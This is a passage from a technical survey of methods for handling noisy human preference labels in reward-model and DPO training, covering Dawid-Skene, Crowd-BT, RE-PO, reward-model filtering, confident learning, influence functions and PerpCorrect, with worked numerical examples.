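Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on errors in patient records. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even if nobody knows the true answers. Applied to preference pairs, the method has four steps:

1. Treat the majority label on every pair as the true one.
2. Compute each annotator's accuracy against these labels.
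3. Use the accuracies to compute the probability that each possible label is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with these probabilities in place of the majority labels, until the numbers settle.

This is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data, here the true labels, are hidden.

Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The most accurate one chooses A and the other two choose B. If A is correct, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. If A and B were equally likely to be correct before the votes, A is now correct with probability 0.108 / 0.150 = 0.72, although the majority chose B. When the method next updates the accuracies, the annotator who chose A gets credit for 0.72 of a correct label, and the other two get 0.28 each.

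The method starts with the wrong accuracies, though. With unlimited labels, these three people would agree with the majority 85%, 81% and 73% of the time, which makes the weaker two look much more accurate than they are. Those figures give A only a 0.33 probability of being correct. The estimates improve with each round, but A doesn't become the likelier answer until the sixth. Dawid and Skene describe EM as slow.

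The votes would also fit if the annotators' accuracies were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 and the true answer to every pair were reversed. Starting from the majority labels steers the method away from this solution.

The original method had no proof that it finds the right error rates. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) lists several later proofs for particular cases. One applies when there are two possible labels and each annotator has a single error rate, which suits preference pairs, but it requires every annotator to label every item.

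### Crowd-BT: reliability inside the Bradley-Terry model

The Dawid-Skene method treats each pair as a separate question, so it needs several labels per pair. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, connected the pairs through Bradley-Terry scores. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator k a reliability η, the probability that the annotator reports the true preference:

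P(annotator k chooses A) = ηₖ · σ(gap) + (1 − ηₖ) · σ(−gap)

This is the flip rule from earlier sections, except that each annotator has their own flip rate, 1 − η. Fitting it to the recorded labels is therefore forward correction with a separate rate for each annotator. Chen and colleagues start with η = 1 for everyone, then alternate between fitting the scores and fitting the reliabilities.

An annotator who clicks at random has η = 0.5, so their labels have no effect. An annotator with η near 0 chooses the worse response almost every time, perhaps after misreading which end of the scale means "better". Suppose the scores, which come mostly from other people's labels, give A an 88% chance of being preferred in each of a group of pairs, but this annotator chooses A only 16% of the time. The η that fits is about 0.05. Crowd-BT then counts each of the annotator's labels for A as evidence for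 B, and the labels are as informative as those of someone who is right 95% of the time.

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators labeling 400 pairs drawn from 100 items, with ten labels per pair, and varied how reliable the annotators were. The table shows how often the fitted scores put two items in the right order.

| Average annotator accuracy | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, starting at η = 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from five checked pairs |
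|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

In the bottom row, most annotators are wrong more often than right. The initial scores are therefore nearly reversed, and Crowd-BT classifies the honest minority as the ones reversing their labels. Estimating each person's starting reliability from five pairs with known answers was enough to prevent this. The 84.9% in the row above may be partly luck, because the plain scores there were only just better than chance and could easily have been worse.

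The gain on real data was smaller. When 624 crowd workers judged which of two texts was harder to read, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry and 66.9% for Bradley-Terry fitted to majority votes. Most of the workers were good, so there was little to correct. They also averaged only about 20 judgements each. Even if the true answers were known, a worker's accuracy estimated from 20 labels would have a standard error of around nine percentage points.

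### Annotators who reverse their labels

Crowd-BT scores a fixed list of items, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared yet. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, combined annotator reliability with a neural reward model for simulated robots. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, multiplies the score gap by a trust value α for each annotator:

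P(annotator k chooses A) = σ( αₖ · gap )

If trust is positive, the labels tend to follow the scores; if it is zero, they are random; and if it is negative, they tend to go against the scores. An annotator with α = 0.5 is unsure when the scores are close but picks the better response 98% of the time when the gap is 8. In Crowd-BT, by contrast, an annotator with η = 0.9 makes careless mistakes at the same rate on every comparison, and so never picks the better response more than 90% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of the field, lists several earlier studies that use such a scaling parameter.

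Like the older methods, TriTrust-PBRL makes the same predictions if every score and every trust value is reversed. A robot trained on the reversed scores would learn to do the task as badly as possible. Hosseini and colleagues start training with all scores at zero and equal trust in everyone, so the direction of the scores depends on whether reliable or reversing annotators are more numerous. They tested every mix of reliable, random and reversing annotators in a group of ten. The method found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversing ones, and failed when reversing annotators were in the majority. When training started from large random scores instead, the success rate with a reliable majority fell to about 57%.

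The robot experiments had four annotators, one of whom reversed the preferences. On a task where the robot sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, and an agent trained on the true reward succeeded every time. The best competing method succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and a method that trusted all annotators equally almost never succeeded. The gap narrowed when the fourth annotator chose at random instead. An annotator who reversed only some labels ended up with trust near zero or slightly above it, so the method gave that annotator's labels little weight and did not invert them. Inattentive annotators are presumably much more common than ones who consistently reverse their preferences, so the gains from inverting labels are likely to be smaller with real people.

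### RE-PO: a probability for every label

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, brought these ideas to language models, and presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026. RE-PO estimates a reliability η for each annotator and a probability w that each recorded label is correct. If p is the language model's probability for the recorded winner, then

w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) )

This is the Dawid-Skene calculation with the model's prediction taking the place of the other annotators' votes. The loss then divides each pair between its two possible labels:

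RE-PO loss = −w · log p − (1 − w) · log(1 − p)

After each batch, RE-PO moves an annotator's η part of the way towards the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch. The same weights work with other preference losses, including IPO.

In the date-ideas pair from the opening section, the model gives the recorded winner a 12% chance, and plain DPO pushes towards it with a strength of 0.88. Under RE-PO the push depends on who supplied the label:

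| Annotator's reliability η | Probability that the label is correct | Push towards the recorded winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.10 |

The push at η = 0.8 equals that of forward correction with ε = 0.2, and this holds algebraically for every pair. RE-PO recomputes w at each training step, so for DPO it amounts to forward correction with a learned flip rate for each annotator. The push is w − p, and w is never smaller than p for an annotator who is right at least half the time. A suspect label from such a person therefore loses influence, but RE-PO doesn't reverse it. Cao and colleagues write that a w near zero turns training towards the opposite preference, which for DPO is true only if η is below one half.

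RE-PO can run without annotator identities by treating the whole dataset as the work of one person. It then learns a single flip rate, and can no longer use differences between annotators to tell flipped labels from real variation in preference.

### RE-PO's results

The main experiments used this fallback because the training data, built from UltraFeedback prompts, had no annotator identities. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with reference answers. Hölder-DPO is a loss designed to ignore extreme outliers.

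| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| rDPO (backward correction) | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

RE-PO also improved three other preference losses on both models, by 1.3 to 4.7 points. Label smoothing beat it in two of those six comparisons.

The seven-point gain on Mistral probably overstates the method's benefit. It came from a starting reliability of 0.9 and an update rate of 0.1. When Cao and colleagues varied one of these settings at a time, the other seven runs gained between 1.6 and 4.9 points over DPO. If the team chose its settings using the same benchmark, these smaller gains are better estimates of the benefit.

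The test with real annotator identities used MultiPref, whose training data come from 227 annotators. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama, and the gains were similar with a different AI judge. These results show that the method works on human labels, but not that the identities helped. The test compared RE-PO only with plain DPO, and RE-PO had already gained 7.0 and 3.3 points on the other data without any identities. A run on MultiPref with one reliability shared by all 227 annotators would have shown whether the identities made a difference.

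Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones from any starting value if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. In a controlled test with artificially flipped labels, the estimates closely followed the true rates. On MultiPref, most annotators' estimates were near 1, with a tail of clearly lower values, but a higher starting value moved the main peak closer to 1. The estimates may therefore be good enough to identify the least reliable annotators, but they don't measure how often people make mistakes.

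Some of the low-confidence labels look wrong. One prompt asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both responses gave the right number, but the one labeled as better then invented more problems and solved some of them incorrectly. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% probability that this label was correct.

### Other recent methods

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes annotator reliability depend on the context and learns it together with the reward. It also computes confidence bounds for the rewards, so a developer can pick the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimated reward. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds rater quality to a Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model, but it ranks fixed items, as Crowd-BT does.

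Hosseini and colleagues describe two more methods. Czempin and colleagues (2025) learn a neural reward and each annotator's expertise together, and use a trusted validation set to choose which version of the model to keep. RGPO (ICML 2026) estimates annotators' reliability and their consensus, and makes smaller updates where reliable agreement is weak.

### What the methods assume

The calculation that gave A a probability of 0.72 multiplied the three annotators' probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model and says that it simplifies reality. Annotators who share a bias violate this assumption, and their agreement makes them look reliable.

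Most of these methods also assign each annotator a single reliability for all pairs. An annotator who receives only difficult medical questions will disagree with others more often than one who receives only easy ones, and so may look careless. GLAD, an extension of the Dawid-Skene model described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), makes the chance of a correct label depend on both the annotator's ability and the item's difficulty.

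Annotators' work also has to overlap, though not necessarily on the same pairs. With a fixed budget of 4,000 labels, Chen and colleagues got better rankings from one label on each of 4,000 pairs (95.5% accuracy) than from ten labels on each of 400 (89.3%). But each of their 100 items appeared in about 80 comparisons, so annotators who never saw the same pair still judged the same items. Most responses in language model datasets appear in only one or a few pairs, so the reward model has to carry information from one annotator's pairs to another's. Hosseini and colleagues prove that rewards and trust values are identifiable, apart from an added constant, the scale and the mirror image, if comparisons connect all the items and shared pairs link the annotators. The proof doesn't show that shared pairs are necessary, and the method also worked in their experiments, where no two annotators labeled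 the same pair, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

If annotators have different tastes, knowing who gave each label tells us only how reliable they are relative to one another. Suppose people truly prefer A 90% of the time, and two annotators have flip rates of 0.1 and 0.3. They choose A in 82% and 66% of similar pairs. They would choose A at the same rates if the true preference were 82% and their flip rates were zero and 0.25. In both cases, the first annotator's rate is twice as far from 50% as the second's, but we can't tell from the labels whether the first annotator ever makes a mistake. As before, consistency between Bradley-Terry gaps could narrow down the flip rates.

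Giving some annotators less weight can also change which content the labels favor. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that, in a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper leaves open whether removing them would improve a reward model. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have used them to screen annotators in advance and would have to estimate inconsistency from the labels.

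### Which datasets keep the necessary information

Among the widely used preference datasets, MultiPref suits these methods best because it has both annotator identities and repeated labels. Each pair has four labels, and each annotator gave about 184 on average. Users can still lose this information if they sample single comparisons at random, which may leave some annotators with only one (*ResponseRank*, 2025). The Reddit TL;DR summarisation data also include worker identities, which *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) used to group workers with similar preferences.

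HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators per pair, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgements that agreed best, which removes much of the evidence about which annotators tend to disagree with the rest. Repeated labels without annotator identities can still help estimate an overall flip rate, but not a separate rate for each annotator.

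Some other open datasets have many annotators but no overlap, because each annotator rates a different set of responses (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025). HH-RLHF, which many of the experiments in earlier sections used, contains only the chosen and rejected texts and doesn't record who chose between them. With data like these, a developer can fit one flip rate or predict errors from the content of the pair, but can't tell a careless annotator from a careful one.

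## How does filtering before training work?

To filter a preference dataset, a developer looks for signs that a label is wrong and removes the pairs that show them. Annotators may disagree with each other, a model may predict the opposite preference, or training on the pair may make a model worse. None of these signs proves an error, so every filter removes some correct labels and keeps some wrong ones.

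### Agreement among annotators

When several people label each pair, the developer can keep only the pairs on which everyone agrees. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and three annotators each independently choose the wrong answer 20% of the time. All three are right on 51.2% of pairs and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so keeping only unanimous pairs discards about half the data and lowers the error rate from 20% to 1.5%. Taking the majority label keeps every pair but leaves 10.4% of the labels wrong.

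A filter that keeps only pairs on which all three annotators agree fails when most people pick the worse response, perhaps because it sounds more confident. If each annotator has a 60% chance of picking the worse response, the filter keeps 28% of such pairs, and 77% of the kept labels are wrong.

Filtering by agreement also makes close calls look more one-sided. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, nobody makes mistakes, and a pair is kept only if three independent labels agree. Then 77% of the unanimous labels favour A. This triples the log-odds, so a reward model trained on the surviving pairs would learn score gaps three times too large. The looser agreement rule used for HelpSteer3-Preference should have a similar but weaker effect.

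### A reward model as a second opinion

Many datasets have only one label per pair, so developers often use an existing reward model to check the label. One rule drops pairs whose responses get similar scores. This helps if annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs. If every label is equally likely to be flipped, the error rate stays the same among the remaining pairs, because the rule ignores the label. In the R3M experiments, such a filter did worse than plain DPO on dialogue but better on summarisation.

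Another rule is to drop a pair if the reward model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and the model picks the better response 80% of the time, whether or not the label is correct. Out of 1,000 pairs:

| | Model agrees with label (kept) | Model disagrees (removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 640 | 160 |
| Label wrong | 40 | 160 |

Filtering lowers the error rate from 20% to 5.9%, but half of the labels it removes are correct. Gao and colleagues also tested a filter based on a reward model's outputs, and they found that noise hurts performance more at high rates. Below a 30% noise rate, ten more points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points, while above 40% they could lower it by 20 to 30. Filtering can therefore help most when the data is very noisy.

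The developer sees only that the model agrees with 68% of the labels. The figure would be the same if every label were correct and the model were right 68% of the time. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports almost the same level of agreement between model-based scores and human labels on 5,200 pairs. Where the two disagreed, training on the labels implied by the scores worked better than training on the human labels. Perhaps most of those human labels were wrong, but the evaluation could also have rewarded the same qualities as the scores.

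### Filtering five open datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the reward model FsfairX to check five open datasets for DPO. In four (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), it scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The share was higher in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, possibly because mistakes in code are easier to see.

The team removed the pairs whose labels didn't match FsfairX's ranking, then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each dataset with and without this filter. Filtering raised the average score on 14 benchmarks, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and code, by 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten comparisons. By comparison, DPO on the unfiltered TuluDPO had raised Llama's average by 3.9 points. The benchmarks don't use FsfairX, so the models didn't improve simply by matching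 its preferences. GPT-4 wrote UltraFeedback's labels, so not all of these results concern human mistakes. On HelpSteer, which people labelled, the gains were 0.9 and 1.5 points.

Most leading developers don't disclose their preference data, so public accounts of filtering come largely from open projects. Djuhera and colleagues published theirs in full when they combined the five datasets into a new one, UltraMix. They kept a pair only if:

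- a language model rated the prompt "good" or "excellent" and harder than "very easy"
- FsfairX agreed with the label
- the chosen response scored above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th for Code-Preference-Pairs

After the team removed duplicates, 170,000 pairs remained. Models trained on them did slightly better overall than models trained on TuluDPO, but worse on coding and instruction following. The filters had changed the mix of tasks. Information-seeking prompts made up 28.5% of the new dataset, compared with 48.6% of TuluDPO, and reasoning prompts made up 5.8%, compared with 19.0%. Elsewhere the paper gives TuluDPO's information-seeking share as 38%, so that difference may be smaller. The team then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs selected using a lower standard for prompts.

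| Training data | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version (170,000 pairs) | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, final version (190,000 pairs) | 56.04 | 62.05 |
| UltraMix without the reward filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix with only the reward filter | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| UltraMix with only the prompt-quality filter | 53.29 | 58.18 |

The final version of UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on six other models, with 30% fewer pairs. Leaving out the reward filter lowered performance by about three points. But using the reward filter alone gave the worst results in the table, even though it had helped when applied to each dataset separately. UltraMix's success therefore depended on both removing suspect labels and choosing which tasks and prompts to keep.

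### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) introduced the method behind the Cleanlab library in *Confident Learning*. The method trains a classifier on the noisy labels themselves, so it doesn't need an existing reward model. The developer gets out-of-sample predictions by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part's labels with a classifier trained on the other parts, so that no classifier checks labels it has memorised.

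The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives that class on items with that label. If the classifier is overconfident about a class, the threshold for that class rises. An item counts as a likely member of a class if its predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. A preference pair labelled B counts as a likely A if the classifier gives A a probability of 0.8. A pair with 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the counts.

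| Recorded label | Likely A | Likely B | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 40 | 200 | 600 |
| B | 60 | 180 | 160 | 400 |

Next, the method scales up each row to include the uncounted pairs. Of the counted pairs labelled A, 10% look like Bs, which implies 60 errors among all 600 pairs labelled A. Of the counted pairs labelled B, 25% look like As, which implies 100 errors among all 400 pairs labelled B. The estimated true totals are 640 As and 360 Bs. Annotators recorded 100 of the 640 As as B (16%) and 60 of the 360 Bs as A (17%).

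These two flip rates form a noise model that a developer could use directly in a forward or backward correction. Confident learning instead uses the counts to select data. The default version removes the 100 pairs in the two cells where the label and the classifier conflict. Other versions remove 160 pairs, the estimated number of errors, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest probability. The developer then trains on the rest, giving each class extra weight to make up for the pairs it lost.

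If the order of the two responses is random, labels A and B are equally common and their thresholds are about the same. Confident learning then applies one rule to both labels, flagging a pair if the classifier's probability for the recorded loser is at least as high as its average probability for recorded winners. The method assumes that the error rate depends only on the true class, which in this case means that every label has the same chance of being flipped.

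Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method can find every error even with imperfect predictions. One condition is that each item has a single true label, which isn't the case for close calls. Suppose people prefer one response 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 60% of the time in the other half, and A and B are the favourite equally often. Suppose also that nobody makes mistakes and the classifier predicts these percentages exactly. The threshold is then 0.67 for both classes, so the method counts only the pairs with a 90% preference. In those pairs, 10% of labels go against the majority, so the method estimates a flip rate of 10% even though no labels were flipped.

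Northcutt and colleagues tested their method mainly on images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they made 20% of the labels wrong. The default filter found 86% of the errors, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. For every 1,000 pictures, it removed about 172 wrong labels and 85 correct ones, which left an error rate of just under 4%. A network trained on the cleaned data reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 78.4% without cleaning.

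Natural errors are harder to identify. When the team checked 500 flagged pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection, 58% had some problem, counting pictures that fit several labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in the original CIFAR-10 labels didn't match the ones people recognised.

### Influence functions

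A developer may care less about whether a label is wrong than about whether the pair harms the model. An influence function estimates this without retraining the model once for every pair:

influence of training pair i on validation pair j = −gⱼᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the loss on training pair i and validation pair j, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the trained model. Giving pair i slightly more weight would move the model's parameters in the direction −H⁻¹gᵢ. Multiplying by gⱼ gives the resulting change in the loss on pair j. If the result is positive, the training pair increases the validation loss. The developer averages the influence of each training pair over the validation set and removes the pairs with the highest values.

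The Hessian of a language model is too large to compute in full, so in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained only 0.12% of the weights of Llama-3.2-1B and approximated the Hessian for those. They trained a reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from TL;DR and used 100 validation pairs to compute the influences. After removing the worst pairs, they retrained the model from the start and measured its accuracy on 1,000 test pairs.

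Removing 10% of the training pairs gave the largest gain, 1.5 points, but it was not statistically significant. The standard error of an accuracy on 1,000 pairs is also about 1.5 points, and picking the best of several removal rates makes a chance gain more likely. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as using all the data. Gradient similarity, a method that needs less computation, replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. It was no better than random removal at finding harmful pairs, though it was better at finding helpful ones.

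The small scale of the experiment may hide a larger benefit. To save computing time, the reward model was given only the summaries, not the posts. A label that correctly ranked a summary lower for misrepresenting its post would therefore have looked like noise. The method also relies on the validation labels being correct. If 20 of the 100 were wrong, those 20 would make the method more likely to keep training pairs with similar mistakes.

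### Relabelling with PerpCorrect

A developer could reverse suspect labels instead of removing the pairs, but reversing a correct label creates a new error. Relabelling therefore lowers the error rate only if more than half of the reversed labels were wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, reversing all 320 disputed labels would replace the annotators' labels with the reward model's. This would correct 160 labels and spoil 160, leaving the error rate at 20%.

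PerpCorrect, which Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) described in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, looks for such labels by comparing perplexities:

difference = log perplexity(chosen) − log perplexity(rejected)

The better response should be more predictable to a model that has learned people's preferences, so a high difference suggests a flip. An untrained model's differences cluster around zero for both correct and flipped labels, so they can't be used to separate the two. Kong and colleagues therefore first train a separate copy of the model with DPO on about 50 cleanly labelled pairs. They then fit two bell curves of equal width to the differences in the noisy data, one centred at −m for correct labels and the other at m for flipped ones. The relative size of the second curve estimates the flip rate ε. Like confident learning, PerpCorrect thus fits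 a noise model and uses it to pick out individual labels.

A label is equally likely to be right or wrong where the curves cross, and PerpCorrect reverses every label above that point. (Two passages in the paper give the opposite rule, which contradicts the paper's definitions.) This works better when the curves are further apart. If ε = 0.2 and the centres are two standard deviations apart, relabelling lowers the error rate only to about 11%. At four standard deviations, the error rate falls below 2%. To separate the curves, PerpCorrect adds the most extreme pairs to the copy's training data, with the suspect ones reversed, and repeats the process. It keeps the version of the dataset whose curves overlap least.

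Reversing a label changes only the sign of the difference, so if every label is equally likely to be flipped, the curve for wrong labels mirrors the curve for correct ones. But if annotators make mistakes mainly on close pairs, most wrong labels will have differences near zero, where PerpCorrect is least able to find them.

Kong and colleagues tested only uniform flips, at rates of 10% to 40%. At every rate on HH_Golden, Llama-2-7B ranked responses more accurately after training with PerpCorrect than with plain DPO, cDPO or rDPO. Uniform flips and HH_Golden's clear-cut pairs both suit the method. The 50 clean pairs also have to be representative, since a model trained only on casual conversations may fail to identify the better of two medical answers. More recent methods assess labels during training instead. *ROPO* (2024) filters repeatedly, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each pair as clean,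 flipped or tied.

### How filters change the data

Filters tend to work best where judging is easy. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong on both easy and hard pairs, and the developer removes every pair on which a reward model disagrees with the label:

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks the better response | 95% | 55% |
| Pairs kept | 86% | 54% |
| Errors before filtering | 10% | 10% |
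| Errors after filtering | 0.6% | 8.3% |

The filter removes nearly half of the hard pairs but hardly lowers their error rate. The mistakes it keeps are the plausible ones, which the reward model gets wrong just as the annotator did. When Northcutt and colleagues applied confident learning to Amazon reviews, the classifier's mistakes also made correct labels look wrong. The simple classifier missed the sarcasm in a one-star review that said, "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b," and suggested a higher rating.

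Hard pairs may also be the ones a model can learn most from. *DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) kept the 5% of HH-RLHF pairs that its measure rated most challenging for an untrained model, without checking whether the labels were correct. The resulting Llama-3-8B model averaged 61.6 when scored by a separate reward model, compared with 57.7 for plain DPO on the full data. *DEFT* also changes the training loss, so the improvement can't be attributed to the selection alone.

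A filter can introduce a bias that the labels didn't have. Suppose the longer response is better in exactly half of the pairs and every label is correct, but the reward model scores long responses too highly. Its rankings match 90% of the labels when the longer response won and 60% when the shorter one won. After filtering, the longer response wins 60% of the remaining pairs, so a model trained on them learns to favor longer responses. Djuhera and colleagues checked FsfairX against a second reward model and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the results come from a quirk of one model but doesn't rule out a bias that both models share.

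## How does correcting for noise differ from filtering it out?

A developer who corrects the loss estimates the noise in the dataset as a whole, such as "20% of the labels are wrong", and may not learn which labels those are. Filtering requires the developer to decide whether to keep or drop each pair, and they can do this without learning how many labels are wrong overall.

| | Correction | Filtering |
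|---|---|---|
| What the developer decides | How often labels are wrong | Which pairs to keep |
| What it needs | A noise model and a flip rate | A sign of error and a cut-off |
| What it costs | More random error in what the model learns | Fewer pairs, and too few of some kinds |
| How it fails | The assumed rate is wrong, or the true rate varies between pairs | The sign misses wrong labels or removes correct ones |

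Some methods combine correction and filtering. FA-DPO corrects for noise but can in effect drop a pair, and confident learning uses estimated flip rates to choose which examples to remove.

Neither approach clearly takes less computation. Backward correction uses scores that training computes anyway, but tuning ε means training the model several times. Yeh and Li give running times for the 160,000 training pairs of HH-RLHF on four H200 GPUs. Their filter scores every pair with six public reward models, which takes less than six hours. A DPO run takes less than an hour and a half, so trying four flip rates would take about as long as filtering.

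*PORT* (2026) describes a method that reweights individual tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) and raises two other objections to filters. First, they bring back the reward model that DPO avoids, which takes extra computation and may generalise badly. Second, they may discard a whole pair when only some of its tokens are at fault. The second objection also applies to most corrections, because they adjust one loss for the whole pair.

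### One dataset with two patterns of error

Suppose a dataset has 500 easy pairs and 500 hard pairs. Every pair has a right answer that all annotators would choose if they made no mistakes, but 20% of the recorded labels are wrong. One developer keeps only the pairs whose two responses get very different scores from a reward model, which in this case are the easy pairs. Another keeps all the pairs and corrects the loss using a noise rate of ε = 0.2.

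If every label is equally likely to be wrong, there are 100 errors among the easy pairs and 100 among the hard ones. The filter throws away half the data and leaves the flip rate at 20%, because flips don't depend on the size of the gap. Correction turns the recorded 80% into (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1, the true rate for both kinds of pair.

If all 200 errors fall on the hard pairs instead, 40% of those labels are wrong. The same filter removes every error, along with every hard pair. The correction still uses the right average rate, but its target for the hard pairs is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.667 instead of 1. For the easy pairs, the target is (1 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.33, which is impossible for a probability, so under the backward loss their score gaps grow until training stops.

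The easy gaps grow in the right direction because all the easy labels are correct. But the gradient from the easy pairs never fades, and it keeps changing parameters they share with the hard pairs, which can harm everything else the model learns. Forward correction has the same target of 0.667 for the hard pairs and also widens the easy gaps without limit, but its gradient on the easy pairs shrinks as those gaps grow.

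The table includes another filter, which drops a pair if the reward model scores the recorded loser higher. The reward model is assumed to pick the right answer in 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, whether or not the label is correct.

| Treatment | Flips spread evenly | Flips only on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 pairs, 20% wrong | 1,000 pairs, 20% wrong |
| Keep pairs with large gaps | 500 pairs, 20% wrong | 500 pairs, none wrong |
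| Drop pairs where the model disagrees with the label | 650 pairs, 7.7% wrong | 730 pairs, 12.3% wrong |
| Correct with ε = 0.2 | Target of 1 for all pairs | Target of 1.33 for easy pairs, 0.667 for hard ones |

A correction with two flip rates, zero for easy pairs and 0.4 for hard ones, would also have the right target in the second column, but the developer would need to know which pairs are hard and how often annotators get them wrong. Even then, the hard labels would contribute little, because 500 labels with a 40% flip rate are worth about 20 clean ones under the error bound that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved for rDPO.

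The filter therefore loses very little information when the flips fall only on hard pairs, but it does lose coverage. A reward model trained only on easy pairs has to extrapolate when it scores answers to hard questions, and those may be the questions where users most need a good answer. If the flips are spread evenly, the 500 discarded labels carry about as much information as 180 clean ones, and discarding them gains nothing.

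### What more data can fix

Correcting for noise adds random error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. Filtering leaves some wrong labels in the dataset, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce their share.

Suppose the shorter answer is better in 90% of pairs, and the developer wants to estimate that percentage from labels with a uniform flip rate, ε, of 20%. The shorter answer is labelled better in 74% of pairs. Correcting with the right ε gives 90% on average. Dropping every pair where an 80%-accurate reward model disagrees with the label gives 85%. The typical errors, which combine this shortfall with random error, are as follows.

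| Labels collected | Correction | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 4.7 points |

Correction becomes more accurate than filtering once there are more than about 160 labels. Preference datasets are far larger than that, but a reward model has to learn far more than one percentage, so filtering may still be more accurate on rare topics.

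The comparison also assumes that the developer knows ε. If the developer assumed a rate of 0.15 when the true rate was 0.2, correction would settle at 84%, slightly worse than the filter, and more data wouldn't help it either.

### How much noise hurts: the 2024 experiments

Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of how different kinds and amounts of preference noise affect language models. They used T5-Large, which was small even for 2024 at 770 million parameters, and trained one copy to summarise Reddit posts (TL;DR) and another to reply helpfully in dialogues from HH-RLHF. Each copy wrote eight responses per prompt, which the team grouped at random into four pairs.

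The team ranked each pair with a "gold" reward model, which had 11 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. They then made the labels noisy, either by flipping them at a uniform rate or by using the logistic and normal rules from the opening section, which put most errors on pairs with similar scores. They trained the models with DPO at noise rates up to 50% and measured how often the gold model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's.

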